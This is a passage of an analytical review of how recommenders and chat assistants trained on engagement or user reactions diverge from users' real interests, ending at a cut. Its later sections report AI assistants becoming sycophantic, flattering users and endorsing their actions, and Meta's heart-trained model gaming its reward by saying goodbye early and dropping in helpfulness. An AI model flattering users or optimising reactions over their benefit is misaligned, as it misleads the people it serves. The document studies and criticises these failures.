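Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value per video. The second case can occur without any impulsiveness. Suppose $p$ is 0 and a cookery channel splits its dal recipe into many short clips, so that $q$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and $v$ falls from 2 to 1.3. Sessions double from 5 videos to 10, but utility falls from 5 to 3.

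More moreish content isn't always worse, because it may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If each video is worth $2 + 0.8p$, the first increases in moreishness help the user:

| Moreishness $p$ | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 5 |
| About 0.9 | 13.6 | 0 |

Engagement is a good guide to user benefit until moreishness reaches 0.5, after which it becomes a poor one. A platform that tracked only session length could not tell when it had passed that point.

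Maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per video. Suppose that $p$ never exceeds 0.1, $v$ is always within 0.05 of 2, and sessions with the best content average five videos. A bound derived by Kleinberg and colleagues then limits the user's loss to about 0.7 units of utility. If $v$ can vary by 0.5 in either direction, the bound rises to about 5.3, so it is only useful when values are very similar.

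Better matching can also raise engagement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a paper about Netflix, presents a model in which a more accurate recommender directs people away from a popular default and towards the title that suits them best, so more people watch something.

Engagement tracks benefit less clearly here than it seems to, because the model counts only whether somebody watches. The extra viewers are people who would have watched nothing without the boost that a recommendation gives a title. They benefit if the boost comes from saving them a search, but perhaps not if it is just a nudge. Somebody who would have watched the popular title anyway and now watches a better one clearly gains, but she doesn't add to engagement.

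### Data that could separate the cases

Platforms can survey some users after a session. In the model, these answers are most useful for comparing versions of the platform. If a change makes sessions longer and users less satisfied, it has probably made the content more moreish.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest checking whether longer sessions on the same version are more satisfying. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. A steady rise is harder to interpret, because moreish content can produce it too. When $p$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 0.8, their formulas give an average utility of 1 for sessions of one video, 2.1 for ten and 5.2 for twenty. A platform might conclude that it has nothing to fix, although removing the moreishness would raise average utility from 2 to 5.

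Another option is to ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the same example, they want five videos and watch eight. The gap of three equals $p/(1-p)$, so $p$ must be 0.75. But a platform shouldn't simply minimise this gap, because people who never visit have no unwanted use, and in the example where moreish videos are also more valuable, users are best off with a gap of one video.

The number of visitors is informative too, because people with better alternatives leave first. Suppose $W$ is spread evenly across users between 0.5 and 1.5, with $v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$ as before.

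| Moreishness $p$ | Average length among visitors | Share who visit | Videos watched per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 100% | 600 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 75% | 600 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 50% | 500 |

A company that tracks only the sessions that take place will see steady improvement while half of its users leave. Total viewing is a better measure, but it still hides the harm at first because it rises when $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5.

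Finally, a platform can interrupt people with a reminder to take a break. The reminder should make little difference to somebody who is still benefiting, but it gives somebody who is only there on impulse a chance to leave. If many people leave straight after a reminder, the content is probably moreish.

A field experiment shows how this test can go wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a campaign of sleep reminders on a major short-video platform caused a lasting increase in both late-night and overall use. The paper attributes the increase to better matching of videos to users after the reminders pushed the recommender out of a policy it had settled into. An analyst who assumed that the videos had stayed the same might have concluded that they weren't moreish. The paper leaves open whether users were better off.

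### Are the videos really independent?

In the model, each video is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this by arguing that a session uses up only a small part of a platform's supply. But *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) identifies similarity between videos as a main cause of fatigue, so a tenth clip of the same kind may be worth less than the first. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as running down with extended use, so somebody may quit because he is worn out, even if the videos are moreish.

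Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which each video is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. If the first video is worth 3, the drop is 10% each time and $W = 1$, the expected length is 11 videos whether $p$ is 0, 0.5 or 0.75, but utility falls from 9.6 to 9.5 and then 9.1. Length stays the same because a user who knows that the videos are moreish leaves earlier when he gets the chance. So moreishness can reduce utility without making sessions longer, though the reduction here is small.

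Past use doesn't change the user in either version. Real habits do build up, as in the experiment that paid people to use their phones less. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness is only part of addiction.

### Do people foresee their own lapses?

The user in the model needn't know $p$ or $q$, but he has to predict his average utility correctly. Suppose he thinks $p$ is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. He expects a utility of 4 and keeps visiting. In fact he watches 14 videos per session and gets a utility of $5 - 9 = -4$. Because he doesn't quit, the platform can't tell from visitor numbers or total viewing that his utility is negative.

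People seem to have some foresight, since many set time limits on their own apps and would pay to keep those limits. But users who expect to lapse can still underestimate how often they will.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) object that the model makes participation all or nothing, whereas real users visit more or less often. In their own model, each session temporarily makes further visits more likely. The effect of impulsive enjoyment fades quickly while that of utility lasts longer, so a platform could in principle use the timing of visits to estimate the two separately.

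This works only if impulses do fade faster. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model and test the method only on synthetic data. Habitual return visits could therefore still look like a sign of utility.

### Should the reflective system have the last word?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual preferences, so the videos of the second phase count for nothing. But a viewer who stays longer than he planned may still laugh. If each of those videos gives him pleasure worth $h$, his expected utility becomes

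$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{p(W-h)}{1-p}.$$

In the example with $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.8$, this is 2 if $h$ is 0, 3.5 if $h$ is 0.5, and 6.5 if $h$ is 1.5. When $h$ is greater than $W$, the extra videos are good for him, and his reflective preference for stopping is mistaken. The evidence for wanting without liking suggests that $h$ is low for some people, but doesn't give its value. The model therefore shows what follows if long sessions contain a lot of worthless time, but only evidence about users can show how much of that time there is.

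### What the viewing replaces

The value of the user's time, $W$, also depends on what they would otherwise be doing. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models this as a choice between a recommended item and something outside the platform. Each option has an enrichment, which is its real value to the person, and a temptation. People pick the option with the higher weighted average of the two.

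Suppose that somebody gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Revising for an exam | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If his alternative is scrolling, recommending the documentary fails because he will scroll anyway and get an enrichment of 1. He will watch the comedy if it is recommended and get 5, so the more tempting recommendation is better for him. If his alternative is revising, either film would tempt him away from something better, so the same hour of viewing would be a loss and the platform should recommend nothing.

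One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

To use this model, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation separately. Anwar and colleagues do so by assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. That assumption is plausible, but ratings can mostly reflect fun, as they did among the film students.

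### Users who try to train the algorithm

People can also change what a platform shows them by refusing to engage. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer who distracts her. She decides whether to start listening, but her impulsive system determines how long she continues. Because the singer keeps her listening longer, an algorithm that maximises engagement will play the singer unless the listener refuses often enough.

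Refusing costs her the smaller pleasure of the singer's music now, in return for calm music later. Let $r_b$ be her reward from calm music and $r_a$ her reward from the singer. When the tastes of other users make the singer the default, refusing is worth it only if she plans ahead by more than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

steps. With rewards of 10 and 8, that is 5 steps. A less patient listener always accepts the singer, and the algorithm keeps playing what she would rather not hear at work. If the singer's reward is 9.5, she has to plan 20 steps ahead, although she then loses much less by giving in.

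A button that signals disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, because it lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without refusing the singer every time. If the nuisance amounts to 1 unit and the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music does, the required horizon in the first example falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. A listener who hasn't noticed that the singer slows down her work has no reason to press the button.

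## How recommender systems try to measure value separately

A button that signals disinterest helps only if the ranking formula gives it enough weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give a formula from leaked TikTok documents, which is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{comment}}P(\text{comment}) + w_{\text{playtime}}E[\text{playtime}] + w_{\text{play}}P(\text{play}).$$

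Employees usually choose the weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. The weights reflect unstated assumptions about what each action indicates. If a comment has five times the weight of a like, a 2% chance of a comment counts as much as a 10% chance of a like, even if the comment would be an insult.

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like, so an angry reaction counted as much as a love reaction. Internal evidence later linked this high weight on angry reactions to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

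### Good evidence that is hard to predict

The best weight for an action also depends on how accurately the platform can predict it. In the model in *Choosing the Right Weights*, a platform ranks two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. Let $f_k$ be how much more likely the user is to take action $k$ on the better item, and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of the error in predicting that action. If the errors are independent, the platform most often puts the better item first when

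$$w_k \propto \frac{f_k}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

Suppose people are 40 percentage points more likely to save the better of two videos, and 10 points more likely to click on it. The variances of the prediction errors are 0.16 for saving and 0.01 for clicking. The weights are then 0.4 ÷ 0.16 = 2.5 for saving and 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10 for clicking. Clicks get four times the weight of saves, although saves are better evidence of value. These weights put the better video first 84% of the time, compared with 77% for weights calculated without the error variances.

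Milli, Pierson and Garg tested this idea on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, using the "love" reaction as their standard of value. Weights that took prediction error into account produced more value by this standard than Facebook's weights did. They also favoured links with less misinformation and from better websites. The result on value depends on how well "love" reactions measure value, and a report on a war crime may be well worth reading without getting many of them. The results on misinformation and website quality are more convincing because they come from separate ratings.

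### Value as a hidden variable

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues treat value as a hidden variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. They learn from data what each user action indicates about $V$. A platform could then rank items by the probability that $V = 1$ given everything the user does.

"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" connects $V$, whether a user values an item, to the logs through an anchor, an action whose meaning is assumed. For Twitter, the paper uses the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumes that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. Few people press such buttons, but the anchor only has to be informative when they do.

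A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that people value half of all tweets, and that those who press the button otherwise behave like anyone else who doesn't value a tweet. For any other action $B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(V=1 \mid B) = 1 - 0.5 \times \frac{P(B \mid \text{See less often})}{P(B)}.$$

If people reply to 2% of all tweets but to only 0.2% of the tweets they want to see less often, there is a 95% chance that a person who replies to a tweet values it.

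But suppose they open 20% of all notifications and 60% of those they reject. The formula then gives a probability of −0.5, which is impossible. The assumption is wrong because people often open a notification to find out what it is before they reject it.

When Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of data on Twitter's recommended notifications, the simplest version gave negative probabilities for almost every action, and they replaced these negative values with zero. They then added to the model the order in which people can take the actions, and finally a link from clicking or opening a notification to pressing "See less often".

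| Action | Simplest model | With the order of actions | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the notification in the app | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Open it from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watch a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Click on a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The full model assumes that once someone presses "See less often", whether they opened the notification first makes no difference to value. It can also account for how the meaning of one action depends on another, which a weighted sum can't. If the person had opened the notification from the home screen, spending a long time on Twitter afterwards raised the probability of value from 0.69 to 0.91. If they had clicked on it in the app, a long stay made almost no difference (0.64 against 0.65). This makes sense because people in the second group were already using Twitter.

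These results are plausible but do little to validate the measure, because Milli and colleagues changed the model when its conclusions looked wrong and then judged the new version by the same standard. They acknowledge that they tested only the measure's internal structure and suggest checking it against surveys.

Besides the anchor, the model depends on an estimate of how often people click when they value a notification. To make this estimate, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter's algorithm chose with notifications sent at random. They assumed that people valued half of the algorithm's choices and none of the random ones. If the algorithm tended to choose notifications that attract clicks for other reasons, the model would wrongly count those clicks as signs of value, a risk the researchers mention.

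The choice of anchor also affects what "value" means. The viewer who regretted his evening might never have pressed "See less often", because each clip amused him at the time. People use the button to reject content on the spot, so a model anchored to it may miss content they regret only later.

### Training on survey answers

A platform can also ask people directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that shows users the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

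The question appears in about 0.5% of video views, and people answer it less than 2% of the time. A million views produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers. The model would learn almost nothing from these answers if engineers simply mixed them with the clicks and viewing times.

Li and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

- The main network learns from behaviour, as before.
- A small set of extra parameters and a separate network learn only from the survey answers, so the behavioural data can't drown them out.
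- The main network then learns from pairs of videos, one that satisfied people and one that didn't.

The third step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. If $m$ is the main network's output and $s$ the survey network's, the loss for a satisfying video $x^+$ and an unsatisfying one $x^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{m(x^+)}{m(x^-)} - \log\frac{s(x^+)}{s(x^-)}\right]\right),$$

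where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training reduces this loss by making the main network favour the satisfying video more strongly. Engineers still have to decide how much the survey losses count relative to the behavioural one, so this method doesn't remove the problem of choosing weights.

For seven days, Li and colleagues compared the new system with the existing one in two parts of the app.

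| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

The results show that a company can improve survey answers without losing watch time, at least for a week. Li and colleagues also interpret the longer viewing as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show this, and videos that are hard to stop watching would also increase watch time. The new system also had networks that the old one lacked, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the survey answers.

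The question measures a quick evaluative judgement. The question appears once someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who leave sooner never see it. It also doesn't measure what viewers give up by watching.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes a rule that does count such costs. It defines the net utility of an outing as its benefit minus the cost of travel. A system should suggest an outing only if the probability that its net utility is at least zero exceeds some threshold. If no outing qualifies, it may suggest nothing. The rule is easier to apply to restaurants than to videos, because a map app can estimate travel time, but a video app lacks the information to estimate what its user loses by watching, such as sleep.

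### Does the survey add anything?

Li and colleagues argue that their survey has good convergent validity because its answers agree with behaviour. People liked, watched and otherwise responded to videos more than usual when they said they were satisfied, and less than usual when they said they weren't.

The survey's agreement with behaviour is some evidence that people weren't answering at random. But the paper uses a survey because behaviour is a noisy and biased indicator of satisfaction, so this agreement can't also show that the survey measures "true" satisfaction. If the two agreed perfectly, the survey would add no information to the behavioural data.

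What matters is incremental validity, meaning whether the survey improves predictions of something else that the company cares about, such as whether people approve of their viewing the next day. Suppose behaviour and survey answers each correlate with next-day approval at 0.4, and with each other at $r$. Together they explain

$$R^2 = \frac{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 - 2 \times 0.4^2 \times r}{1 - r^2} = \frac{0.32}{1 + r}$$

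of the variation in approval. Behaviour alone explains 16%. Adding the survey raises this to 16.8% if $r$ is 0.9, and to 26.7% if $r$ is 0.2. In this example, the survey is most useful when it agrees with behaviour least. A low correlation isn't enough by itself, though, because random answers would also have one. The company would have to ask people the next day.

In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) try to find when unfamiliar recommendations stop benefiting people. They acknowledge that they had only behavioural data and no satisfaction data, so as stand-ins for utility they used whether the person's next choice was among the recommendations and whether the session continued.

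In old music-listening logs, one recommender predicted people's next choices less well as its recommendations became more varied. Ayiku and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had reached the limit of how much exploration benefits them. But those people never saw the recommendations, so suggesting a band they would have loved counts as a failure if they hadn't heard of it. The decline may only show that varied choices are harder to predict. Whether a session continues isn't a safe measure of utility either, because in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions also get longer when content is moreish, meaning that it makes people want to keep consuming.

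### Inferring value from the timing of returns

Agarwal and colleagues avoid both surveys and session length by using the timing of return visits. In their model, a session raises the rate of visits $t$ days later by

$$a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1 t} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2 t}.$$

The first term is the effect of impulse, and the second is the effect of utility. Each $a$ is the average number of extra visits that the session directly causes through that effect, and each $b$ is how fast the effect fades. The simulations mostly set $b_1$ to 4 and $b_2$ to 1.

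Suppose one session is mostly impulsive ($a_1 = 0.4$, $a_2 = 0.1$) and another is mostly useful ($a_1 = 0.1$, $a_2 = 0.4$). Each directly causes half an extra visit on average, so a simple count of return visits would be the same for both, even though the timing of those visits is very different.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, impulsive session | Extra visits per day, useful session |
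|---|---|---|
| Just after | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The platform knows what each session contained, so it can learn which kinds of content go with slowly fading effects and recommend more of them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is possible under certain conditions, one of which is that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real recommenders would often violate this condition, because they learn from every visit.

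The method may also need a lot of data. One simulation used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for one imaginary user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Fewer might be enough, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

Even with unlimited data, the model can only separate a fast effect from a slow one, and the slow one could be habit. Useful content also doesn't always bring people back, since someone who learns to make dal from one video may have no reason to return. Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may keep returning to an app that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They still expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, and cite evidence that utility and long-term retention go together.

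### The commercial case for engagement

Platforms have good commercial reasons to predict engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, along with the public evidence. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The usual feeds also take content quality into account, so these losses don't measure the effect of ranking by engagement alone.

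Giving weight to quality usually costs some engagement at first, but it can pay off later.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more posts seen after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than in a comparison group after three months |

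Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short could easily have led both companies to the wrong decision. For the same reason, the small rise in retention at Kuaishou is weak evidence of any long-run effect.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. Several said that at least one model trained on survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that other surveys did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this link. Li and colleagues have since provided experimental evidence, but it covers only one week.

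Because so few people answer surveys, platforms have to rank items by predicted answers. At one platform, these predictions correlated with the real answers at about 0.2, so they explained only 4% of the variation. Even so, they are useful when there are many videos to choose from. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the top tenth of videos by prediction would score about 0.35 standard deviations above average in the real answers. But the models predict answers partly from engagement, so a survey-trained ranking still relies in part on the same clicks and uses the survey answers to weight them better.

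It's harder to show that a ranking change improves people's lives. These changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. With a standard statistical test, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes roughly 6,300 survey answers in each group, and detecting 0.01 takes about 157,000. Only the largest platforms can collect that many, and the surveys interrupt the people who answer them.

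Some platforms also choose survey questions whose answers match their existing measures of quality. Several workshop participants had tried different wordings to find such questions. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Choosing questions this way may help a company justify demoting bad posts, but the answers are then not independent evidence that its measures were right.

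Choosing surveys by whether they raise retention causes a similar problem. A survey might correctly identify videos that leave people content to close the app and go to bed. Showing more of these videos might reduce visits, and a company that keeps only the surveys that raise retention would then drop this one.

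## Chat assistants trained on user reactions

A chat assistant writes its own answers, whereas a recommender can only choose among existing videos. A company that trains an assistant on user reactions can therefore change every sentence of those answers.

Engineers usually train chat assistants on user reactions through reinforcement learning. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. Users react to very few answers, so engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would react. The reward model can then score answers that no user has seen.

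*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, mentions several reactions that could serve as rewards. Each reflects more than one construct.

| Reaction | What it could reflect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Momentary approval, because the answer pleased the user or seemed to meet a need | The answer may be flattering or wrong |
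| Heart emoji | Hedonic satisfaction, especially with a warm tone | People also use hearts to say goodbye |
| Another message | Attention | The first answer may have failed |
| Return the next day | Task success or considered approval | The cause may be habit or an unsolved problem |

Suppose the traveller with the power bank asks an assistant where to pack it and gets a wrong answer. She gives the answer a thumbs-up, stops writing because she thinks she has what she needs, and comes back the next day to ask about restaurants. Training on ratings or return visits would reward the answer, and training on conversation length would penalise it, but none of these signals depends on what happens at the airport.

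### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction, which users of Meta's assistant can add to an answer. They found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Giving hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52%. Cheerful people may both give more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes users return.

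Users give a heart to about one answer in 1,000. The researchers trained the reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% and labelling the rest 0. An answer that solved somebody's tax problem would therefore usually get the same label as one that made the problem worse.

The researchers then trained three versions of Meta's Llama model. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the three versions.

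| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%.

The models trained on hearts became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The models also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart as they sign off. In one example, the user said hello and the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Rewarding continued conversation would probably lead to too many questions instead, since questions keep people talking. Training on a reaction that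 only partly reflects value can increase the part unrelated to value.

The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely send a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

They nevertheless describe the training as maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. Some of the drop could reflect disagreement about what counts as helpful, because the score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' judgements, and those annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. This defence is less convincing when an assistant says goodbye in the middle of a conversation, since few users would want that.

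### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Four days later it began restoring the previous version. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The more detailed second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy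 in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone changing the primary reward. Suppose that somebody shows the assistant a bad business plan.

| Answer | Primary reward | Predicted user reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If user reactions have a weight of $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the candid answer wins as long as

$$0.8(1-w) + 0.4w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.7w,$$

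which means that $w$ has to be below 0.4. Above that, training favours flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process also had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' doubts, and now calls that the wrong decision.

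The test with users was also not fully independent of the update's training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the things it measures in such tests, so the update may have done well partly because its training had rewarded thumbs-up responses.

The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when tests with users go well. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

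The episode doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the flattery, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI described thumbs data as a normal part of training in its first account, and didn't explain in either account how the new signal differed from earlier uses.

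### Flattery and quarrels

Experiments can test more directly whether people prefer flattering advice and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and report that the models did so 49% more often than people.

On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The Decoder, a news site, reads the 48% as percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase would put them at only 58%. Percentage points are probably right, because Cheng and colleagues describe another difference in the same way when the human rate is zero, and a relative increase from zero is impossible. The rates also exclude answers that took no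 explicit position, and a typical model took an explicit position on only 885 of the 3,027 questions.

In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans compared a sycophantic assistant with one that disapproved of the user's actions. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat.

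| Effect of the sycophantic replies | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. Participants in the live chat also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the assistant with similar questions. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

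Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. In the live chat, the researchers also heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

The experiments also did not measure considered approval, because people rated the replies straight away. There is some reason to think they would have changed their minds, since participants often described the sycophantic assistant as objective, fair or honest. People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion lack the information that considered approval requires. Researchers could tell participants how the assistant worked and ask them to rate the replies again a month later, when some would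 have talked to the other person.

### Ratings of conversations that people may regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how people rated real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential, in which the assistant may encourage false beliefs, take over the user's moral judgements, or make decisions that should depend on the user's own values. For example, some people repeatedly asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

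Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe form, encouraging false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

The researchers used a Claude model to classify more than 500,000 conversations from the feedback data. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three forms.

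A smaller group of conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Those who had acted against their values or accepted moral judgements that weren't their own gave ratings well below average. These people often expressed regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

The ratings are low partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases. Still, the pattern suggests that thumbs ratings match people's considered approval mainly after they have seen the consequences and recognised a mistake. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, so their approval isn't good evidence that Claude had helped them.

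The high ratings for disempowerment potential are harder to interpret. Somebody who struggles with words may be glad, even on reflection, that Claude wrote a difficult message for him, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting desire to defer. The study also has no ratings of other replies Claude could have given. It shows that a company can't reliably detect these conversations from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it doesn't show that most users would later disapprove of them.

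A reward model's scores can also differ from users' raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one that the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model therefore didn't show the preference that users' ratings suggested, but it didn't discourage disempowering answers either. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was noisy, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

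### Time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

This aim is close to task success, but OpenAI also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. On the same day, Willison (2025) quoted the head of ChatGPT as saying ChatGPT was on track for 700 million weekly active users. Return visits are as ambiguous for chat assistants as for search engines. OpenAI also expects people it helps to keep subscribing, so it has a commercial reason to want them to return.

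The statement describes OpenAI's aims but doesn't show what it trains on. OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it didn't name the new rewards or measures. The evidence about the April update is stronger because OpenAI said thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had been one of the rewards. The evidence from Meta's experiment is stronger still because the paper reports the weights and the results.

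A company could also increase the time users spend while keeping its promise not to train on it. If people give more thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, and flattery makes them talk for longer, training the assistant to earn thumbs-up will lengthen conversations. Training on heart reactions at Meta might instead shorten them, by making the assistant say goodbye too soon.

Training directly on long-term outcomes is difficult. Han and colleagues suggest trying retention and trust as rewards, but warn that retention is hard to model. If somebody reads 40 answers on Monday and returns on Thursday, it isn't clear which answer brought them back. Sharma and colleagues also recommend including long-term outcomes in preference training, but this is a research proposal, not a description of how Anthropic trains Claude.

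### What users notice and raters miss

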